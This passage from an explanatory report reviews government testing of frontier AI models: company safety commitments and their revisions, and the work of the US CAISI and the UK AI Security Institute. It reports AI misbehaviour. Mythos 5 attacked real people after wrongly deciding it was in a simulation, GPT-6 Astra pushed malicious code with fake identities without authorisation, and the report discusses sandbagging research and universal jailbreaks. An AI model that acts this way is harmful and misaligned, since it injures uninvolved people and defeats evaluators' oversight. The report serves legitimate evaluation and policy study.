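The two columns use different standards. Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, against an ideal they call aspirational, so the low numbers on the right do not mean that companies broke the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, for example, got only 10% for its written promises to share information with governments and other companies, though it had an agreement with CAISI.

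The Seoul commitments say it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but Stelling and colleagues found that every framework scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Companies typically used words like "severe" without defining them. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a public report on a model's tests and limits, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

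### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a broken promise concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public for free on 25 March 2025, without an accompanying safety report. According to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental".

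Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the card did not mention outside testing until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revised version did not name the testers.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", in a letter reported by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that Google also told TIME it had given the British institute the model only after the release.

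The lawmakers had a good case that Google broke the spirit of its promises, because calling a model experimental does not reduce the risk if the public can use it freely. It is harder to show that Google broke the exact terms. The White House text required a report on each significant release but set no deadline. The Seoul text called for external red-teaming but did not require that a government take part or that outsiders finish before release. Google's conduct conflicts most clearly with the nonbinding Bletchley statement that outside tests should happen before deployment.

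### The arguments for and against relying on promises

Companies can make voluntary promises quickly. The White House announced that the companies were making theirs "immediately", when Congress had passed no law on the subject. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

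Promises can also help lead to laws. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy had motivated its staff to build better filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but California, New York and the EU later required companies to have such frameworks.

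The main argument against the commitments is that companies face no penalty for breaking them. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can decline to join, do only part of what they promised, or act in ways nobody can check, while the public believes the problem is being handled. Coverage is also uneven, as DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures and describes unverified self-reporting as their only means of accountability. That description fits the pledges themselves, though by then government institutes were testing some models under separate agreements.

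Some of these faults can be fixed without a law. Wang and colleagues suggest that promises specify what evidence would show compliance, and that companies report on their progress after, say, six months. A company could still change its promises.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was relevant to testing mainly because it was the deadline for the frameworks companies had promised in Seoul. The four additional companies signed the Seoul commitments just before the summit, and xAI issued a first draft of its framework on 10 February, the day the summit opened.

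A year later, at the New Delhi summit, companies made a new set of promises. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian developers among the signatories. They agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI so as to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate models across languages and cultural contexts. These evaluations test whether a model works well in Hindi or Tamil, for example, rather than whether it can help make a weapon. The Seoul promises still stood, but the New Delhi commitments did not strengthen them. TIME noted that the new commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

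### How companies have changed their promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks at seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu found 306 material changes to existing promises, such as changes to a promise's scope or to how firmly it binds the company. Of these, 75% weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. This does not show that the frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker, because companies also added 173 new promises and the count weights trivial and vital promises equally. Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions.

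Several of the changes affected outside testing or the thresholds for dangerous capabilities:

- OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and the company's list of changes did not mention this.
- xAI's February 2025 framework promised outside red-teaming of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it said only that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.
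- Google DeepMind dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. It said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies often did not point out such changes. Eight revisions came with an explanation, but these explanations omitted 30% of the material changes entirely and described another 34% only vaguely. xAI explained none of its four revisions, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to give reasons publicly.

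The most important change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second, more demanding list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to stay in line with that list only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

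Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections its old policy called for. Stelling and colleagues note that the previous version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some cases if a competitor lacked equivalent ones.

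Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise of a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with little or nothing redacted. This could give outsiders a better view of Anthropic's reasoning, but the reviewers cannot make the company pause.

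At Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The promise made no exception for what competitors might do, and Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did at length.

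## The US testing centre and its agreements with developers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, gets access to American frontier models through agreements it negotiates with each developer. These agreements are firmer than the promises companies made at Bletchley and Seoul because each names the company and the agency that will test its models. However, the developer doesn't have to act on the results. CAISI has also had little money and a rapid turnover of directors.

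### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards and is not a regulator. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) puts the centre's initial budget at $10 million and reports that its consortium of outside organisations has more than 280 members, including major AI developers.

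In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) described the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, the centre would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and help write guidelines and voluntary standards.

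The institute was already doing much of this work before it was renamed, since Biden's October 2024 memorandum had made it the main contact for developers. CAISI also took on new commercial duties. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In May, Lutnick had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it".

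The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still begins with the 2025 wording about industry's point of contact, but "SI" replaces "AI".

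### What the agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The agreements let the centre use each company's major new models before and after release. They also provide for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The centre, working with its British counterpart, can suggest safety improvements to the developers.

The agreements don't require developers to follow the suggestions or delay a release, or anyone to publish the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

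For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services, with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. These safeguards include separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The models' trained refusals stayed in place, according to the report, so CAISI had more access than a customer but less than a helpful-only version would give.

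By May 2026 CAISI also had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website and gave no explanation, Transformer reports. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, but the public no longer had an official account of what the three companies had agreed to.

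CAISI also has agreements with other kinds of organisation. NIST lists a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The second agreement is meant to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. CAISI's findings could affect developers' sales if agencies refused to buy models that did badly.

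### Joint tests with Britain

On 1 April 2024, the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. They planned to develop common testing methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes carried out their first joint pre-release test on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results in November 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They gave the model questions and practical tasks, in some cases with software tools, and compared it with earlier models. In the American tests, it solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). Known jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most of the cases tested.

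The evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. The model solved 45% of the same 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The best comparison model again solved 35%.

The institutes called these findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. A model often scores higher when testers spend longer on it or give it better tools, so such scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum. The developers could use the results before release, but both reports came out after the models had gone on sale, too late for the public to do the same.

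The partnership continued after the change of president and the centre's change of mission. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's published evaluations since 2025 have been of Chinese models. It needs no agreement with their developers, who usually release the weights for anyone to download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on servers it rented. This gave CAISI fuller access to GLM-5.2 than to the American models in the comparison, but too late to influence GLM-5.2's release.

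CAISI's first large report of this kind, on DeepSeek in September 2025, found that one of the company's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 on one set of school competition mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English.

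The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows where the gap was widest. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on the Chrome browser's engine | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
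| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: expert science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

All five models score close to full marks in science and mathematics, so those tests no longer distinguish them. The American models lead in hacking and in large programming tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

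GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the pattern of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

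odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has even odds of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

The Kimi K3 test combined ExploitBench with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". In the simulation, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models.

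There are several reasons to read these comparisons with care:

- **Few attempts.** One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The strongest American models succeeded six and seven times, and six in ten is compatible with anything from 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is more informative.
- **Spending limits.** The testers stopped each network attack after 100 million tokens. A model that reasons at great length may run out before it has shown its full ability, while a real attacker could keep paying.
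- **Thin evidence.** Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks.
- **Sensitivity to set-up.** GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, which came out six days later. Z.ai's recommended prompt also raised its mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.
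- **Unrealistic networks.** "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the target.

CAISI's summaries can also understate a model's test results. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, and about seven points higher on both mathematics tests. CAISI's reports also cover downloads and stock-market value, which have more to do with commercial rivalry than with danger. CAISI has a duty to promote American AI, so it has an interest in how Chinese models are perceived.

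None of this suggests that CAISI rigged the results. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended settings and first reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the model resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The gaps in hacking ability are too large for small changes in set-up to explain, but the number of months between the two countries' models is much less certain.

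The gap may not offer much protection. On 17 September 2026 CAISI published an assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their conclusion about the model's abilities is consistent with CAISI's.

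### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI needs other agencies for tests that involve secrets, such as details of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

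The members of the taskforce that CAISI chairs share expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Sharing the work is sensible because a small civilian office could not hire specialists in all of these. But chairing the taskforce doesn't give CAISI authority over its members, and in June 2026 Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the classified cyber tests to the NSA and other agencies rather than to CAISI.

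### Money, authority and leadership

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. A small budget limits how many models CAISI can test thoroughly, especially when a single attempt at a network attack can use 100 million tokens.

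No statute sets out CAISI's tasks, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it without asking Congress, as Lutnick did. Bills in Congress would give it a legal basis, and one would raise its budget to $20 million.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

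CAISI has skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but its influence is less clear. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the June 2026 decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. Transformer also says that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable describe several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI contributed less, but companies choose what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have passed on findings too sensitive to publish.

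### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

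According to the Journal, the instruction followed growing concern that advanced models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use, which kinds of target it can break into and which jailbreaks work. A company may also share more about an unreleased model if it knows the results will stay private. The White House did not make this case. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

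Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible".

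Publishing overall scores while keeping successful jailbreaks and working attacks secret, as CAISI had been doing, is a better policy than a general halt to publication.

The halt was also partial. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, a joint report on Kimi K3 six days later and its GLM-5.3 assessment in September. So ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But all three publications were about Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison.

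The need to protect companies' confidential information explains this pattern better than the security argument, which fits it poorly. Publicly identifying GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks also helps criminals choose what to download, and nobody can recall its weights. Reports on closed American models carry less of that risk, because their developers can fix a weakness or cut off a user. Whatever the reason, the public now depends more on American developers' own accounts of their models.

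CAISI has continued to publish guidance on methods. The most recent guidance from NIST is a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

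Critics told the AP that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI had little say over the biggest decisions about AI models in the spring and summer because of its distance from the White House, so better access might give its test results more influence.

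But with informal reporting, if staff have to send findings to the president's advisers before anyone else sees them and no law requires publication, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result came from the testers or from the people who edited it. The AP noted that Trump had asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that his administration had not said how it would check compliance.

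## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regularly publishes detailed test results for the leading American models, while CAISI now publishes such results only to compare those models with Chinese ones. UK AISI has no legal right to access any model, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, which they often do before release. In its first two years, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, and no other government body has published as much about what such models can do.

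### From taskforce to security institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million in funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute is a research organisation within a government department, not a regulator, so it can't fine developers, delay releases or compel anyone to answer questions.

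In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its formal remit, but its tests of frontier models continued much as before because weapons and cyberattacks had been its main subjects from the start.

UK AISI's funding explains much of its output. Transformer's comparison with CAISI implies that UK AISI has a budget of a little under $90 million a year and more than three times CAISI's staff. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

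### Why developers let it in

UK AISI negotiates access with each company, and the company decides which model to hand over, in what form and for how long. In 2025 the government signed cooperation memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are not legally binding. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, while OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before release with its cyber safeguards switched off.

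In return, UK AISI's specialists find weaknesses that developers can fix before criminals find them. The specialists can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. A company can also cite the institute's tests when governments ask whether it is being careful. Some developers probably hope that cooperating will make legislation less likely.

UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and outsiders can't see what it has agreed not to publish. But its public record suggests that it hasn't held back much. On 28 September 2026, while its access to new American models was in dispute, it published an unflattering study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install (Constantin, 2026). It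 created fake identities and pushed such code into simulated open-source projects without authorisation. UK AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### How it measures cyber ability

UK AISI also tests models in chemistry and biology, but its cyber results are the most detailed. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would take. At 80% reliability, the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

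In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The difference is large over a year:

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A horizon that doubles every eight months becomes 2.8 times as long in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes 5.9 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

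The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that UK AISI later used with CAISI to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version of it succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, three times in ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times in ten.

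### Testing the safeguards

UK AISI's safeguard evaluations measure how much work an attacker must do to get dangerous help from a model. Its red-teamers look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request in a subject, and record how long the search takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

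That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, which would put off a casual attacker but not necessarily a skilled and patient one. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

### Zero Energy

The institute's methods are clearest in its report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, a cyber range that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted route to the target, so a model has to find its own way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own in a network designed to be secure.

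Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on Windows computers. An intruder who takes over the corporate section therefore does not automatically control the research one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity.

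Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's accounts. The institute told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section, and gave no hints. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often log in with the hash itself.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz give the results:

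| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | none |
| Median time per success | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | – |

The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide, and the median cost of $168 is still far less than a professional would charge for two days of work. With so few runs, the true success rates could be lower than 100%. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a rate as low as 74%, and eleven in eleven with a rate as low as 72%. But the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is too large to be chance.

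The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

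An error in the range's router let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services, and the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into any outward-facing machines. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have got through the outer defences. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the rest of the task was hard.

UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, about two weeks before the report came out. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. UK AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company's models, so it is not possible to tell from this range whether OpenAI is ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)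 mentions plans to test some models from other companies.

### What the tests can miss

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. It completed twelve runs of about 15 hours each, some 185 hours in total, so it must have run several at once. Running copies in parallel produces more results in a short period, but it doesn't give testers more time to work out why a model failed and try again with better tools. To partly address the shortage of time, UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise.

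A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. A small token budget can cause this. UK AISI's time-horizon estimates allowed a model 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The smaller limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and the tester might have recorded a failure.

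The institute acknowledges that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could each have improved the Zero Energy results. It did not measure how much the models would help human attackers, who are most defenders' main concern at present.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI and its partners studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A little extra training on correct answers restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This training also requires deep access that developers seldom give.

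Other errors arise when a model believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will behave better than it would in real use. UK AISI ran into the opposite problem in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task during one of the institute's cyber evaluations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that this would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

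Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even though a developer can always object that the model misbehaved only because it knew nobody would be hurt. After July, that seems right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. This also bears on how to read the 29.2% in the GPT-6 Astra study, which is a rate in simulations and not a forecast for ordinary use.

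The incident also raises the question of whether the institute can contain the models it tests. A body that tests models with their safeguards off needs stronger containment than an ordinary customer does. The institute published a report on the incident, and on 1 October it described changes to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

The simulated network also differed from a defended one. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff or AI systems responding to alarms. An attacker who works for 15 hours in a real company's network might well set one off. The testers had also turned off a group of Windows features that help protect login secrets, because these did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

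Zero Energy was in some ways harder to attack than a typical company network, because it had no employees to trick and no old, forgotten equipment. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which could make an attack either easier or harder. The models' success is good evidence that they can carry out original attacks on well-configured systems, but much weaker evidence that they could succeed against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

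UK AISI itself identified nearly all of these limits, and it has addressed some of them by building harder ranges. "The Last Ones" had no defensive software. The obvious next step is a range with an active defender, preferably an AI system, since a human team would be expensive to keep on duty for dozens of runs.

### The 2026 dispute over access

The institute's dependence on goodwill became a practical problem in September 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give partners at home and abroad access as quickly as possible.

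On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

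Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company confirmed what it had withheld.

This was a request, not an order. But in June the US government had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models, so the company had good reason to comply.

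The American argument is partly reasonable, because if a new model can break into well-protected networks, a government will want to repair its own before more people have access to the model. But UK AISI's testers are a small group in an allied government, and if they get a model only after its release, they cannot warn the developer in time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, allowing developers to give the institute early access again. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Straits Times, contained no confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute's tests of a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra a month later are consistent with the Telegraph's report, but they don't show whether American agencies had tested the model first.

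### The promised British law

A statute could give UK AISI a legal right to the access it must currently request. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would turn developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers. Parliament had passed no such law by early December 2026.

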